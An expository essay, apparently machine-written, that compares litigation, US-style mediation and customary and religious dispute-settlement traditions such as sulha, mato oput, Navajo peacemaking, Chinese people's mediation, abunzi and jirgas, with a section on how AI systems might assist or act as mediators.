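# AI Mediators and Different Traditions of Dispute Settlement

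## What is mediation, and how does it differ from a trial?

In mediation, a third party helps people in a dispute reach an agreement but has no power to impose one. People have practised forms of it for thousands of years. Mediation is now also a profession, with training courses, codes of conduct and fees. The profession took its present shape in the United States from the 1970s and spread from there. More recently, AI systems have begun to do parts of a mediator's work. Their builders must decide, knowingly or not, what a dispute is, who may speak about it and what counts as a good outcome. Traditions of dispute settlement differ on all of these.

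The main methods of settling disputes differ in who controls the process and who controls the outcome. *Comparing ADR Processes*, a US government guide, ranks them by how much control the disputants keep. (ADR, or alternative dispute resolution, means methods other than a trial.) In negotiation, the guide explains, the disputants keep full control, including the freedom to end without a result. In mediation, they let a third party run the conversation, but they decide the outcome and may leave at any time. In arbitration, a third party chosen by the disputants or under a contract gives a binding decision, which courts will review only on limited grounds. American practice also includes non-binding arbitration. In adjudication, a court or tribunal decides who is right under the law.

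| Method | Who controls the process | Who controls the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiation | The disputants | The disputants |
| Mediation | Mostly the mediator | The disputants |
| Arbitration | The arbitrator, under rules the disputants agreed beforehand | The arbitrator |
| Adjudication | The court | The judge or jury |

A settlement is an agreement that ends a dispute, whether or not the relationship recovers. Reconciliation is the repair of a relationship after a wrong. Two neighbours arguing over a bill can settle and never speak again, or reconcile while the bill stays unpaid. If their talks end without an agreement, they have reached an impasse.

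### A quarrel in court

In an invented case, the roots of Marsh's maple have lifted the paving of Dunn's drive. Dunn wants the tree cut down and $6,000 for new paving, and Marsh refuses both. Dunn then saws off the branches that hang over the fence, and the two stop speaking.

If Dunn sues, the case follows an adversarial procedure, in which each side presents its case against the other to a neutral decision-maker. U.S. Courts' guide *Civil Cases* describes the steps in federal court. A dispute over a tree would normally go to a state court, where the steps are much the same.

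Dunn, now the plaintiff, files a complaint, pays a fee and serves a copy on Marsh. The complaint must describe the damage, explain how Marsh caused it, show that the court has jurisdiction and ask for relief, such as money, an order to stop the harmful conduct or a declaration of the parties' rights. The next stage is discovery, when each side must give the other its documents and the names of its witnesses. Dunn's lawyer may also take Marsh's deposition, which is testimony given under oath before the trial and recorded word for word by a court reporter. Either side can file motions asking the judge to rule on evidence or procedure.

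At the trial, the judge applies the rules of evidence to decide what the court may hear. Witnesses wait outside until they testify, so that they do not fit their stories to someone else's. If Marsh's lawyer asks Marsh who planted the maple, Dunn's lawyer can object that the question is irrelevant. If the judge sustains the objection, Marsh does not answer. After the closing arguments, the jury, or a judge sitting alone, decides whether Marsh is responsible and how much Marsh owes. Dunn has to prove the case by a "preponderance of the evidence", which means showing that the claim is more likely true than not.

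Judges encourage the parties to settle, and most civil cases do so before a verdict, some while the jury is deliberating, according to the American Bar Association's *Steps in a Trial*. A settlement does not usually state that anyone was right or wrong. The alternative to mediation is therefore often a settlement that two lawyers negotiate with a trial date in mind.

### The same quarrel in mediation

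In interest-based mediation, the mediator looks behind the parties' stated demands for needs that they can trade or jointly meet. The best-known text on this approach is *Getting to Yes*, a 1981 negotiation handbook by Roger Fisher and William Ury. Alberstein's *Forms of Mediation and Law* lists the book's four principles as separating the people from the problem, focusing on interests (the reasons for a party's demands) rather than positions (the demands themselves), inventing options for mutual gain, and insisting on objective criteria.

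The mediator opens with a joint session, explains the ground rules and asks each neighbour for an account. Dunn says the tree must go, and Marsh says it was there first. No rules of evidence apply, so Marsh can mention that the maple was the last thing a mother planted, and Dunn can complain about years of leaves in the gutter. According to *Mediation and Adjudication in the Small Claims Court*, disputants can discuss their past relationship and the likely consequences of each solution, whether or not these bear on the legal claim. Disputants also have more control than in court, and the paper records the common expectation that they will therefore find the process fairer. Fairness in how a dispute is handled, as distinct from its outcome, is called procedural justice.

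Next the mediator asks why. Dunn's father, who uses a wheelchair, has moved in and cannot cross the broken paving. Marsh wants shade in summer and a keepsake of the mother who planted the tree. Marsh is also angrier about the saw than about the money.

The mediator may then meet each neighbour alone, in what is called a caucus. There Dunn admits that a lawsuit would cost more than the drive, and that cutting the branches was a mistake. The neighbours then meet again and list options without committing to any, such as felling the tree, cutting back the roots, putting a barrier in the soil, building a ramp, sharing the bill or apologising. They choose among these using independent standards, in this case an arborist's opinion on whether the maple would survive root-cutting and two quotes for the paving. In the written agreement, Marsh pays for a root barrier and half the paving, while Dunn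 drops the demand for felling, apologises for cutting the branches and promises to ask next time. Both benefit because Dunn cared more about a level surface than about the tree, and Marsh would rather pay than lose it. Benefits from such trades are called joint gains.

Mediators vary in how they use private meetings. Stipanowich's *The International Evolution of Mediation* (2015) reports a survey of 130 experienced mediators, nearly three quarters of whom practised in the United States. About 40% usually or always began with the parties in separate rooms. A quarter usually or always kept them apart throughout, and 29% never did. Of the 37 who practised outside the United States, 38% never began with separate rooms, compared with 17% of those practising in the United States. Some mediators promise to keep whatever they hear in private secret unless the party releases it, while others pass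 it on as they see fit unless the party forbids it. Under the second rule, Marsh might learn of Dunn's regret before Dunn had decided to express it.

Unlike a court, a mediator does not rule on who was right, and a mediated settlement sets no precedent for similar disputes. The anthropologist Kevin Avruch notes that Virginia's state courts advise against mediation where a party wants a precedent, where a family case involves continuing abuse, or where one side is far more knowledgeable than the other. In *Context and Pretext in Conflict Resolution*, Avruch (2003) also recounts a harsher view from the anthropologist Laura Nader, who held that the movement's "harmony ideology" pacifies people, who may lose legal rights as a result. The legal scholar Carrie Menkel-Meadow answered that such critics overrate the justice available in many courtrooms and underrate the harm an adversarial process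 does to the people involved.

### How the American model arose

American mediators were settling strikes long before the modern mediation movement, which is usually dated to a 1976 conference in St Paul, Minnesota. The conference was named after Roscoe Pound, the jurist who had lectured there 70 years earlier on popular dissatisfaction with the courts. Chief Justice Warren Burger asked the Harvard law professor Frank Sander for a paper on dispute resolution. Sander taught family law and taxation, had done some labour arbitration, and said he was not an expert. He had been struck by how badly the courts handled family disputes and how promising arbitration looked for labour disputes.

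Sander proposed a "comprehensive justice center" that would send each case to the process that suited it. An American Bar Association magazine illustrated the idea with a cover full of doors, and the name "multi-door courthouse" stuck. Three decades later, in *A Dialogue Between Professors Frank Sander and Mariana Hernandez Crespo* (Sander and Hernandez Crespo, 2008), he said the idea was simple but hard to carry out, because someone has to decide which cases belong in which process, a problem he was still working on. Official backing came quickly. By August 1976 the Pound Conference Follow-Up Task Force (1976) had produced a report with a section on neighbourhood justice centres. Its chairman, Griffin Bell, became Attorney General the next year and set up an office in the Justice Department to improve the administration of justice.

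Stipanowich attributes the growth that followed to worry about the cost and delay of lawsuits, and to a wish to let people resolve their own disputes and perhaps save the relationship. *Getting to Yes* supplied a method drawn from the study of negotiation, and Alberstein shows how strongly the method still reflects that origin. In her reading, the parties are rational maximisers who want to enlarge the pie before dividing it, and the mediator resembles a smart, pragmatic lawyer who is good at closing deals. In a 2011 survey of lawyers at Fortune 1,000 companies, about 97% of those who replied said their company had used mediation in the previous three years.

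The model spread first to other common-law countries, including Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Continental Europe adopted it much less. Stipanowich cites a 2010 study, published under the auspices of the European Commission, which put mediation at about 0.5% of litigated cases in Europe. Austria had 2,377 registered mediators in 2012, and a 2013 report put the number of mediations there at between 500 and 2,000 a year. Italy, which requires a preliminary meeting with a mediator before a lawsuit, claimed more than 200,000.

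Trials also differ between legal traditions. The trial described above belongs to the common-law tradition, in which the parties' lawyers gather and present the evidence. In the civil-law tradition of continental Europe and Latin America, which covers criminal as well as civil cases, the law rests on codes and the judge generally does more to establish the facts. *Selecting Mediators and Representing Clients in Cross-Cultural Disputes* (Abramson, 2006) gives the example of an American party who wants extensive discovery and a civil-law party who sees no need for it. "Western" dispute resolution is therefore a loose term. In the debate over mediation, it generally means the American professional model, which many Western countries seldom use.

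### Three styles

Even within that model, mediators disagree about how far to push the parties. Zumeta's *Styles of Mediation* describes three approaches. A facilitative mediator runs the process, asks questions and looks for the parties' interests, but gives no opinion on the outcome and does not predict what a court would do. This style developed in the volunteer centres of the 1960s and 1970s, often without lawyers present. The mediation between Marsh and Dunn followed it.

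An evaluative mediator works more like a judge holding a settlement conference, and is usually a lawyer. The mediator might take Marsh aside, say a court would probably award the paving but not the felling, and ask whether the difference is worth the legal fees. Supporters say that clients who cannot agree want an answer, and want to know that it is fair. Opponents find this coercive and point out that the prediction may be wrong.

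Transformative mediation aims instead to improve how the parties deal with each other. Robert Baruch Bush and Joseph Folger, who named it in 1994, hold that damage to these dealings is the worst effect of a conflict. People come to feel weak and become self-absorbed, and each condition makes the other worse. *Transformative Mediation* (Bush and Folger, 2010) describes how the mediator supports two shifts in the opposite direction. "Empowerment" is the move from weakness to strength, as a party becomes calmer, clearer and more decisive. "Recognition" is the move from self-absorption to some understanding of the other side. The parties shape the process as well as the outcome, and an agreement is optional. If Dunn came away understanding what the maple meant to Marsh, the session would have achieved something, even if the drive were still broken.

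The US Postal Service chose this as its only model for mediating workplace conflicts. Bush and Folger report that postal employees named better interaction among their most important reasons for using mediation. They also cite a study in which nearly all the negative metaphors people used for conflict expressed powerlessness or alienation. This is fair evidence of how conflict feels, but it does not show that most people would rather repair the relationship than fix the practical problem. Colleagues who see each other every day also have more reason than strangers to want the relationship repaired. Critics call the approach too idealistic and of little use in business or court matters.

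The three styles overlap in practice. The legal scholar Leonard Riskin drew a grid with two axes, which Wolters Kluwer's *Has the evaluative label outlived its usefulness?* explains. One axis runs from facilitative to evaluative. The other, often forgotten, runs from narrow problems, such as how much one party should pay, to broad ones, such as improving conditions in a community. Mediators move around this grid during a single case. Stipanowich quotes one who was "facilitative in the morning and evaluative in the afternoon". Wolters Kluwer's *We Should Replace Mediation Models with a Unified Conceptual Framework* proposes dropping the labels as misleading. But they still mark a real choice, because a party who hears a mediator predict the verdict bargains differently afterwards.

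### The charge that the model is not universal

In the 1990s David Augsburger, John Paul Lederach and Avruch, none of them lawyers, each published a book asking whether the American model of mediation suited the rest of the world. Wolters Kluwer's *The "Future" of Mediation and Dispute Resolution* summarises their case. They compared interest-based mediation with traditional methods elsewhere and concluded that using a detached professional was a local custom, which those who exported the model had mistaken for a norm. Such a mediator is a neutral outsider, trusted for having no ties to either side, while many communities prefer an insider whose ties are the reason they trust him or her. The three also thought that the focus on interests neglected relationships and emotions, and that separating the people from the problem could mean not taking the people seriously enough.

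Lederach found the training overly prescriptive and biased towards Western values, according to the Program on Negotiation's *Is Cross-Cultural Conflict Resolution Education Collaborative Enough?*, and wanted trainers to develop methods together with local people. According to a summary of *Culture and Conflict Resolution*, Avruch argued that overwhelmingly North American, white, male and middle-class authors had written the theory, generalising from their own experience. In a later article, he wrote that most courses treat culture as a communication problem, something to learn about so that the usual method runs more smoothly. But culture also shapes what people count as an interest, which interest-based negotiation takes as given.

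Barsky (2000) lists the assumptions. The mediator must be impartial. Rational, step-by-step problem-solving is the preferred way to deal with conflict. The parties should separate the people from the problem, their power must be roughly equal, and they can agree on objective standards of fairness. Marsh and Dunn met all five conditions without noticing when they let a stranger into a family matter, worked through it step by step, and accepted an arborist's word as decisive.

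Defenders of the model reply that parties everywhere have interests, and that the critics define the word too narrowly. For Abramson, an interest can be saving face, preserving a relationship or upholding a community's norms. He once mediated between two Latin American businessmen and an American company that had lost their goods. The company's lawyer could not see why the men wanted an apology until it emerged that they had already spent almost as much on fees and travel as they were claiming. Wolters Kluwer's article on the future of mediation makes a similar argument and adds needs to interests, including collective needs and needs about the process. It accepts that the three critics were probably right about mediation as practised at the time, but doubts that they were right about the principle.

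The reply works for the content of disputes, since parties can negotiate over an apology as well as a sum of money, as Marsh and Dunn did. But if an interest is anything a party cares about, then everyone has interests by definition. That definition also leaves open who should mediate, whether the talks should be private, and whether anyone besides the parties should have a say. Abramson quotes a study of mediation in Brunei in which the settlement has to suit the community as well as the disputants and teach others how to behave, which confidential talks cannot easily do. He also describes a party from a small West African country who refused to negotiate with someone he thought had acted unethically, preferring to risk losing in court. That refusal could be called an interest, but a mediator could offer little in exchange for it. In the Kluwer Mediation Blog's *Confessions and Ramblings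 of a Recovering Universalist* (2011), a mediator who took part in a Singapore project on culture describes giving up the belief that the interest-based model needed only minor adjustments from place to place.

### Where AI can come in

An AI system can enter a mediation at several points, and each raises the same questions about assumptions. Its most modest role is intake, where it collects each side's account and sorts cases before a mediator sees them. Asking Dunn for the amount claimed already begins to turn the quarrel into one about money. The system can also translate between the parties' languages or draft agreements. Abramson's example of an American lawyer who wants every contingency in the contract and a Japanese lawyer content with general principles suggests how much a standard template could determine.

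An AI system can also advise a human mediator. *AI Mediation*, an article from Harvard Law School's Program on Negotiation, lists tools that search and summarise large files, suggest questions about the parties' underlying interests and predict whether a party will accept an offer. Most of the tools it covers assist trained mediators rather than replace them.

A mediator who proposes terms comes closer to deciding the outcome. The Program on Negotiation describes a lease dispute in which the landlord wanted $550,000 and the guarantor would pay no more than $120,000. At an impasse, the mediator, Myer Sankary, asked ChatGPT for a figure, and it gave $275,000. Without revealing the number, he asked both sides whether they would accept it if they failed to agree. They said yes, resumed talks and settled at $270,000. The article attributes the settlement to their reluctance to let a chatbot decide,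 which is plausible, though a single case cannot show it. The arrangement was also no longer pure mediation, because the chatbot's figure would have bound both sides if the talks had failed again, and the definitions above class that as arbitration.

Finally, an AI system can mediate alone. From here on, "AI mediator" means a system that addresses the disputants itself, not one that only assists a human mediator. Most of the recent ones run on a large language model (LLM), an AI system trained on text to produce language. Like the mediator for Marsh and Dunn, an AI mediator asks the questions, chooses what to pass from one side to the other, and either suggests terms or leaves that to the disputants.

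## How do customary practices settle disputes and repair relationships?

In customary settlement, a community resolves disputes by its own unwritten norms and through its own recognised figures, such as elders. The mediator is usually an insider, unlike the stranger Marsh and Dunn accepted. Many customary practices also aim to reconcile the parties, who will go on sharing wells, markets and funerals. The best-documented cases are killings, where the stakes are far higher than in a quarrel over a tree.

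### Sulha

*Sulha* is an Arab rite of reconciliation. Muslims, Christians and Druze in the Galilee, in northern Israel, practise it and consider it older than Islam, though the related term *sulh* also has a place in Islamic law. The anthropologist Sharon Lang studied about fifteen large cases there in the 1990s. In *Sulha Peacemaking and the Politics of Persuasion*, she explains that a killing exposes all the men of the killer's extended family to revenge. Within a day, his close male relatives are supposed to go to the most respected men of the area and beg them to form a *jaha*, a delegation of notables. In practice the plea may be a phone call, but someone has to make it. One sulha collapsed when people learned that the notables had started without being asked.

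The delegation visits the bereaved family to offer condolences and ask for a truce. Meanwhile the killer's male relatives, and sometimes women and children too, leave their homes, partly for safety and partly to show remorse. In *Sulha*, Pely describes about seventy members of one family, 43 of them under eighteen, who had to leave their village two days after police detained two relatives as suspects. If the bereaved family refuses a truce, the notables come back day after day, in growing numbers. One family refused until an elder brother banged his fist on the table and said he was for peace, because he could not bear to see such respected men beg any longer.

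Lang explains this persuasion through *sharaf*, or honour. The killing has humiliated the victim's family, and revenge would restore its standing. The notables offer to restore it another way, by coming to an ordinary family to ask for a favour when they are normally the ones who grant them. They also tell the family that the highest form of honour is to forgive when one is strong enough to take revenge.

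Officially, the delegation then sets the compensation according to precedent, which makes this step arbitration, but the two families privately haggle through the notables. The usual sum for a murder was about 100,000 shekels, then worth some $30,000. Details vary by mediator. Fuad Zaghayer, a tribal judge, described his routine in National Geographic's *The Judge* (2014). He asks for a truce of three and a half days, returns with 150 to 200 men to negotiate, and expects a down payment of 30,000 to 40,000 Jordanian dinars ($45,000 to $60,000).

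The rite ends in public. The victim's father ties a knot in a white banner, and the notables walk the killer through the village, surrounding him in case someone attacks. He and his male relatives shake hands with every man in the victim's family. At one ceremony, the victim's brother pulled a knife from his sock during the handshakes and stabbed the killer, but such attacks are rare. The money changes hands in a transparent bag so that everyone can see it. Leaders of both families and a few notables sign a peace agreement. Only a few people sign because breaking an agreement that everyone had signed would insult nobody in particular. The killer's family then drinks bitter coffee at the victim's home and gives a feast for hundreds of men or more.

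In a sulha, the families of a killer and victim shake hands before the whole village. They do not have to be sincere, because a family that resumed the feud afterwards would disgrace itself. The killer still faces trial in the criminal courts, though judges may shorten the sentence after a sulha.

The process takes from six months to several years. Lang found that virtually every murder case ended in reconciliation, and one notable told her that only 1–2% were still open. But his reputation depends on success, and notables describe even a case that has dragged on for decades as "pending". A sulha may also be completed only after a revenge killing. After a killing in the village of Makir in 1993, the victim's family refused peace and killed a man from the other side a year later. The families then exchanged equal sums and shook hands.

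### Mato oput

Among the Acholi of northern Uganda, reconciliation after a killing leads to *mato oput*, "drinking the bitter root". The fullest account is *Roco Wat I Acoli* (2005), a study by the Liu Institute for Global Issues in Canada, the Gulu District NGO Forum and Ker Kwaro Acholi, the organisation of Acholi traditional leaders. Ker Kwaro Acholi had a stake in the reputation of *mato oput*, but the study describes the practice's failures in some detail.

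After a killing, elders cut off all contact between the two clans to prevent revenge. The clans stop eating together, greeting each other and intermarrying. The killer must then confess, and elders insist that he do so voluntarily. He has a strong reason to, because many Acholi believe that the dead person's angry spirit, or *cen*, brings nightmares, illness and death to the killer's family until the family makes amends.

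A go-between trusted by both families, usually an elder, carries messages until the families can talk calmly. They then meet before a chief at a neutral place to establish what happened and agree on compensation. Ker Kwaro Acholi has tried to standardise the payment at 16 cows for an intentional killing and 10 for an accidental one, and the killer's whole clan contributes. In the past, the clan gave a girl in marriage, and her first child took the dead person's name. Families now pay cattle or money towards a bride price instead, but some elders consider the matter open until the bride's first child is born.

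In April 2005 the researchers watched a ceremony at a displacement camp in Pajule for a killing that dated from 1977, when a man fatally wounded another with a catapult stone during a drinkers' quarrel. A court tried the killer, who was free after 17 months, and the judge advised him to reconcile with the victim's family. Over the following years, two of his brothers, five of his children and one of his wives died, and his elders blamed *cen*. The elder in charge of compensation said the killer's clan paid six cows in 1987 and two more in 2004. At the ceremony, the clans advanced on each other with sticks, shouting insults. They cut a sheep and a goat in half and exchanged the halves. Representatives knelt with their hands behind their backs and drank the bitter root mixed with blood and alcohol. Afterward, everyone ate together.

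Nearly four months later, the killer's family said the bitterness had gone, but the dead man's mother refused any contact until she received a personal apology and a cow she was still owed. His father would exchange greetings but nothing more. His sister, whom nobody had consulted because she had married into another clan, felt relieved but noticed that the killer never greeted her. The people interviewed disagreed about the compensation, putting it anywhere from seven to sixteen cows. But the dead man's father no longer feared further killings. The rite had ended the danger of a feud but only partly repaired the relationship.

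The researchers partially recorded 50 cases completed between 2000 and 2005, more than half of which had begun in the 1960s and 1970s. These cases don't show a success rate, because they exclude those in which the killer never confessed or the family could not pay. The chief mediator in Pajule knew of nine cases that had stalled for lack of money.

The rite also varies. At another camp, Pabo, the representatives sipped the drink and spat it out. The 50 cases included accidental killings, but *Reconciliation among the central luo of northern Uganda* (Mwaka and Obol Olango, 2023) concluded from interviews with eight elders and a ceremony in 2019 that the culprit must have caused the harm knowingly for the rite to apply. It also found that the proper rite for grave harm between the Acholi and another ethnic group is instead *gomo tong*, the bending of spears.

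### Navajo peacemaking

Mato oput depends on confession, but Navajo peacemaking avoids dividing people into offenders and victims. *Hózh̨óji Naat’aah*, by the Judicial Branch of the Navajo Nation, attributes conflict to *naayéé'* (monsters), such as jealousy and anger, which disrupt *hózhó* (harmony). Everyone involved may have both helped cause the conflict and suffered from it.

The peacemaker is a *naat'áanii*, a leader, teacher and healer. The Context Institute notes that the community chooses this person. Unlike an impartial referee, a peacemaker scolds, pleads, cajoles and tells stories about how the Holy People overcame monsters, to bring the group to a decision that the people in conflict make themselves. Relatives, workmates and others affected by the trouble may speak with the group's permission, but observers may not speak or even gesture.

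A session opens with a prayer and introductions. The participants name the problem and talk it through, and the peacemaker uses teachings to bring out the feelings and the truth beneath it. They then discuss *nályééh*, or reparation, and close with a prayer and often a meal. The courts' account describes two uncles who had quarrelled for years. One put a turquoise necklace over the other's head and thanked him for being his brother. The next day the other brought him a horse and thanked him in the same words. Neither apologised, but each had accepted some responsibility.

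Participants consent to the process, usually in writing, and give their sacred word to keep to the outcome. Relatives help enforce it by contributing to the restitution and watching over the person who did the harm, according to DailyGood's *The Navajo Notion of Justice*. These accounts describe how peacemaking ought to work and don't show how often agreements last. The scolding is also hard to reconcile with the courts' statement that healing comes without outside coercion. A participant who knows the peacemaker as a community leader may find it difficult to disagree.

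### People's mediation in China

China has turned local mediation into a national system. In 2023 it had about 700,000 people's mediation committees and nearly 3.2 million mediators, 410,000 of them full-time, according to Ministry of Justice figures in China Daily (2023). The mediators handled 11.8 million disputes in the first nine months of that year. The courts run a separate system of mediation before trial, much of it online.

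Under China's People's Mediation Law of 2010, village and neighbourhood committees set up most people's mediation committees, and the service is free. The mediators are typically local people with some standing, but they work under the guidance of justice officials, so their authority is partly official. With the disputants' consent, they may bring in relatives, neighbours or colleagues. Nobody has to admit wrongdoing. The agreement binds the disputants like a contract, and if both ask a court within 30 days to confirm it, the court can enforce it.

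Officials present this work as part of the "Fengqiao experience". In the early 1960s, the authorities in Fengqiao, a town in Zhejiang province, had residents reform supposed class enemies locally instead of having the police arrest them. Mao Zedong recommended the method to the whole country in 1963. The phrase now means resolving conflicts locally before they reach the courts or higher officials, and Xi Jinping has promoted it repeatedly.

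On the island of Weizhou, a tourist destination, for example, most travel disputes concern prepayments and business practices. *Dispute resolution system sees high success rate* (Yang, 2023) reports that a centre there resolved 94.85% of disputes. The service may be useful, but the figure does not measure whether tourists recovered what they had lost. A hotel and a short-stay guest also have little relationship to repair. A scholar quoted by China Daily said of the model as a whole that, as people move around more and their values diverge, the moral expectations of a small community lose influence and the law matters more.

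### Abunzi committees and jirgas

Rwanda has also built a traditional role, the *abunzi* or "those who reconcile" (The Commonwealth, *People-Centred Access to Justice Strategy, Rwanda*), into its legal system. Under a 2016 law, local councils elect residents known for their integrity to unpaid committees, and many small civil claims must go to a committee before going to court. The members first try to bring the disputants to an agreement. If that fails, they decide the case, and a dissatisfied party can appeal and eventually go to court.

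*Programmes*, published by Rwanda's Ministry of Justice, reports that 81.4% of citizens were satisfied with the abunzi committees in 2025 and that the committees "handled" 99.5% of the disputes they received. Because a case can be handled without an agreement, the second figure doesn't measure how many disputes were settled. The satisfaction figure is more informative, though it comes from a government that wants the committees to succeed.

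The Pashtun *jirga*, a council of elders in Afghanistan and Pakistan, has much less to do with the state. Its members are usually senior men trusted for their standing and knowledge of Pashtunwali, the Pashtun code of conduct. The parties, often whole families or tribes, typically give the elders authority to decide before the talks begin, so the process resembles arbitration more than mediation. An offender's family may formally ask for pardon, but the council can rule without a confession. Social pressure, fines and sometimes a tribal militia enforce the ruling. *Jirga in Afghanistan* (Fazli, Maidin and Omoola, 2024) credits the system with swift, accessible and affordable justice.

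### The practices compared

The table sets the six practices beside the two methods that Marsh and Dunn might have used.

| Practice | Who mediates or decides, and why people trust them | Who counts as a party | Must anyone admit wrongdoing? | What ends the matter | What enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sulha | Notables, for their honour and experience | Both extended families | The killer's family must show remorse, sincere or not | Payment, handshake, signed peace, coffee and a meal | Public witnesses and the signatories' honour |
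| Mato oput | An elder whom both sides trust, then chiefs | Both clans | Yes, the killer must confess freely | Compensation, a shared drink and a meal; for some, a child named after the dead | Fear of *cen* and pressure from the clans |
| Navajo peacemaking | A community leader, for wisdom and teaching | Those in conflict decide; others affected may speak | No one assigns blame, but participants must face the truth | A joint decision, reparation and prayer | A sacred promise and relatives' supervision |
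| People's mediation | Local mediators, for their standing and official role | The disputants; relatives or neighbours may join | No | An agreement | Contract law, or a court that has confirmed the agreement |
| Abunzi | Elected residents, for their integrity | The disputants | No | An agreement or the committee's decision | The courts |
| Jirga | Elders, for their standing and knowledge of custom | Often families or tribes | Not always | The council's decision | Social pressure, fines and sometimes force |
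| Trial | A judge or jury, for their office and the rules that bind them | The plaintiff and the defendant | No | A judgment or a settlement | The state |
| Interest-based mediation | An outsider neutral, for training and impartiality | The disputants | No | An agreement | Contract law |

Some of these differences are smaller than they look. Acholi go-betweens and Galilean notables carry offers between the parties, much as an American mediator does between private meetings. A defender of interest-based mediation could also fairly describe the bereaved family's honour as an interest, which the delegation satisfies in exchange for the family giving up revenge. But honour depends on what other people think, so a mediator could not restore it in a confidential session, however well the two families understood each other there.

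Customary mediators also differ in the facts they seek. Acholi elders need to know whether a killing was intentional, because the answer affects the compensation. The notables Lang met cared much less about such facts, and one thought it was ridiculous how much attention the O. J. Simpson murder trial gave to factual detail. He saw the purpose of a settlement as returning two families to normal relations.

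### Pressure and exclusion

Mediation depends on the freedom to refuse an agreement, and a sulha leaves the victim's family little of that freedom. One notable told Lang that his delegation keeps begging until the family "cannot refuse us". Laura Nader's objection that a "harmony ideology" pacifies people applies at least as well here as to American mediation. Lang replies that honour already pushes the family towards killing, and that the rite gives them a respectable way out. That argument is strong when the alternative is another death, but much weaker in a dispute over land or wages, where the person under pressure may simply be giving up a good claim.

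The Acholi put more weight on consent. For *'The Cooling of Hearts'*, Anyeko, Baines and colleagues (2011) surveyed 1,145 people in displacement camps about truth-telling after the long war between the government and the Lord's Resistance Army, a rebel group that abducted many children and made them fight. More than 90% wanted some form of truth-telling, but 96% thought that nobody should be forced to take part. They were divided on the setting, with 61% preferring a public one and 39% a private one. Those who preferred a private setting had good reason to be afraid, since in at least one place a mob had killed former rebels who confessed in public.

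Women usually have less say than men. In the Galilee, they watch the sulha from windows and the edge of the crowd, and none is held when a man kills a woman of his own family. Acholi women could give evidence but never presided over an open court, and in the Pajule case the mediators missed facts that only women knew. Khan, in a report for the United States Institute of Peace, finds that consensus in Afghan customary settlement is often between unequal parties and reflects the authority of those who resolve the dispute. Women lose rights that Islamic law would give them. *Pashtuns and the Pashtunwali* (2024) describes forced marriages under the code and notes that the current Afghan government has issued decrees against the parts of it that conflict with Islam. In Pakistan, Canopy Forum's *Jirgas* (2025) discusses the killing of Bano Bibi and Ehsan Ullah and argues that jirgas in some regions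 perpetuate violence, largely with impunity.

Defenders answer that custom can change from within. Women in Swat, in northern Pakistan, have set up their own jirga, and Rwandan law reserves at least 30% of committee seats for women. Two of the four people who conducted the Pajule ceremony were women, but the women of Pajule had little part in deciding the facts and the compensation beforehand.

Elders and notables also gain from their role. A successful sulha leaves both families in the mediator's debt, which can help him in the next local election. Powerful families are also harder to bring to terms than weak ones. Acholi elders told the researchers that the courts are worse, because money can buy a verdict from a local court, and quoted a saying, "I beat you and then I win". But people trust elders less than they once did. The chief mediator in Pajule said that victims' families used to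 accept elders from the killer's clan as neutral but now sometimes attacked them. He asked for robes that would mark mediators as peacemakers.

### The state and invented tradition

Governments have their own reasons for supporting customary settlement. Rwanda uses mediation to reduce its court backlog. Officials quoted in The New Times' *Court case backlogs could be reduced to 25% by 2029* expect the backlog to fall from 63% of cases in 2024 to about 25% by the end of the decade. In China, public order is a further aim. In a speech included in Sinocism's *Fifth National Conference on the Work of People's Tribunals Held in Beijing*, Chen Wenqing, the Communist Party official who oversees the courts, urges them to rely on mediation as a foundation and links their work to social tranquillity. A mediator who must help keep an area quiet has a reason to discourage justified complaints. Supporters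 can point out that millions of people get free help near home, which matters to anyone who cannot afford a lawsuit.

A state can also weaken a customary practice by adopting it. The 2021 study *Jirga, Its Role and Evolution in Pakistan's Pashtun "Tribal" Society* argues that a regulation the British introduced in 1901 undermined the elders' authority and the jirga's importance.

Some critics doubt that the traditions are as old as their supporters suggest. Mato oput attracted international attention after 2004, when the International Criminal Court began to pursue the rebel leaders and many Ugandans looked for an alternative. Anyeko and colleagues summarise the dispute. Tim Allen called the revival an "invention of tradition" that aid agencies, foreign donors and the government had politicised. Adam Branch argued that outsiders were strengthening particular power holders and patronising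 the Acholi. Sverker Finnström replied that Allen had distinguished too sharply between traditional and modern justice, since people in a war use whatever helps them to cope. Paine (2014), in *Ker Kwaro Acholi*, largely agrees with the critics and describes the chiefs' organisation as a re-invented authority and a new power base.

A practice's age is a poor test of whether it works, though. The Navajo Nation created its Peacemaker Court only in 1982, and the Navajo Nation (2012) describes today's peacemaking as an adaptation of the traditional process. The stronger objection is that customary practices may not work on the scale of a war. Most of the chiefs and elders interviewed for *Roco Wat I Acoli* thought that mato oput could not simply be extended to the war, because many fighters did not know whom they had killed and so could not confess to the right clan or compensate it. Mwaka and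 Obol Olango reached the same conclusion about mass killing.

In August 2026, Uganda's judiciary authorised the chiefs of 57 Acholi chiefdoms to settle civil disputes (Kitara, 2026, *Judiciary mandates Acholi chiefs to carry out alternative dispute resolution*). It gave them training, certificates and case registers, and will review their progress after three months. Justice Phillip Odoki said the cases would go back to where they belonged before colonialism. But he told the chiefs to leave murder to the courts, although mato oput exists to settle killings. He also told them to take on domestic violence, where women have particular reason to worry about a panel of elders. Betty Acan Tino, prime minister of the Koch clan, said that the chiefs needed more guidance and that many people preferred to take such cases to the police, probation officers or community development officers.

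## How do religious traditions settle disputes?

Acholi families could stop giving a girl in compensation for a killing and pay cattle instead, because the custom was theirs to change. Religious law is harder to change in this way, since believers hold that some of its rules come from God. People in a dispute may trade away what belongs to them, but not a duty to God or someone else's right. Islam, Judaism and Christianity all encourage believers to settle disputes, but they differ on which matters can be settled.

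### Islamic law

Verse 4:128 of the Quran, about a wife who fears her husband's neglect, describes settlement as best. The Arabic word is *sulh*, which in Islamic law means an amicable settlement made by contract, without the public ceremony of the Galilean sulha. Al-Ramahi (2008), in *Sulh*, calls it the preferred process and result in any kind of dispute. Courts do not always act on this preference. *The Concept of Sulh in Islamic Law*, a study of the Sharia courts in Katsina State, Nigeria, describes heavy caseloads and courts that had not formally adopted the rules of sulh.

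The mediator needs no official position, because the parties' consent makes the agreement binding. But according to a saying attributed to Muhammad, Muslims may make any settlement except one that permits the forbidden or forbids the permitted. Suppose a shopkeeper owes a supplier $10,000 and cannot pay this month. A mediator focused on the parties' interests might propose a payment of $11,000 in a year, because the shopkeeper needs the delay more than the supplier needs the cash. Under Islamic law the extra $1,000 is *riba*, a forbidden increase on a debt, even if the shopkeeper consents. The supplier may wait without charge, take collateral or forgive part of the debt. Jurists disagree about whether a creditor may accept less in return for early payment. Most classical jurists rejected this, but the medieval scholar Ibn Taymiyya allowed it.

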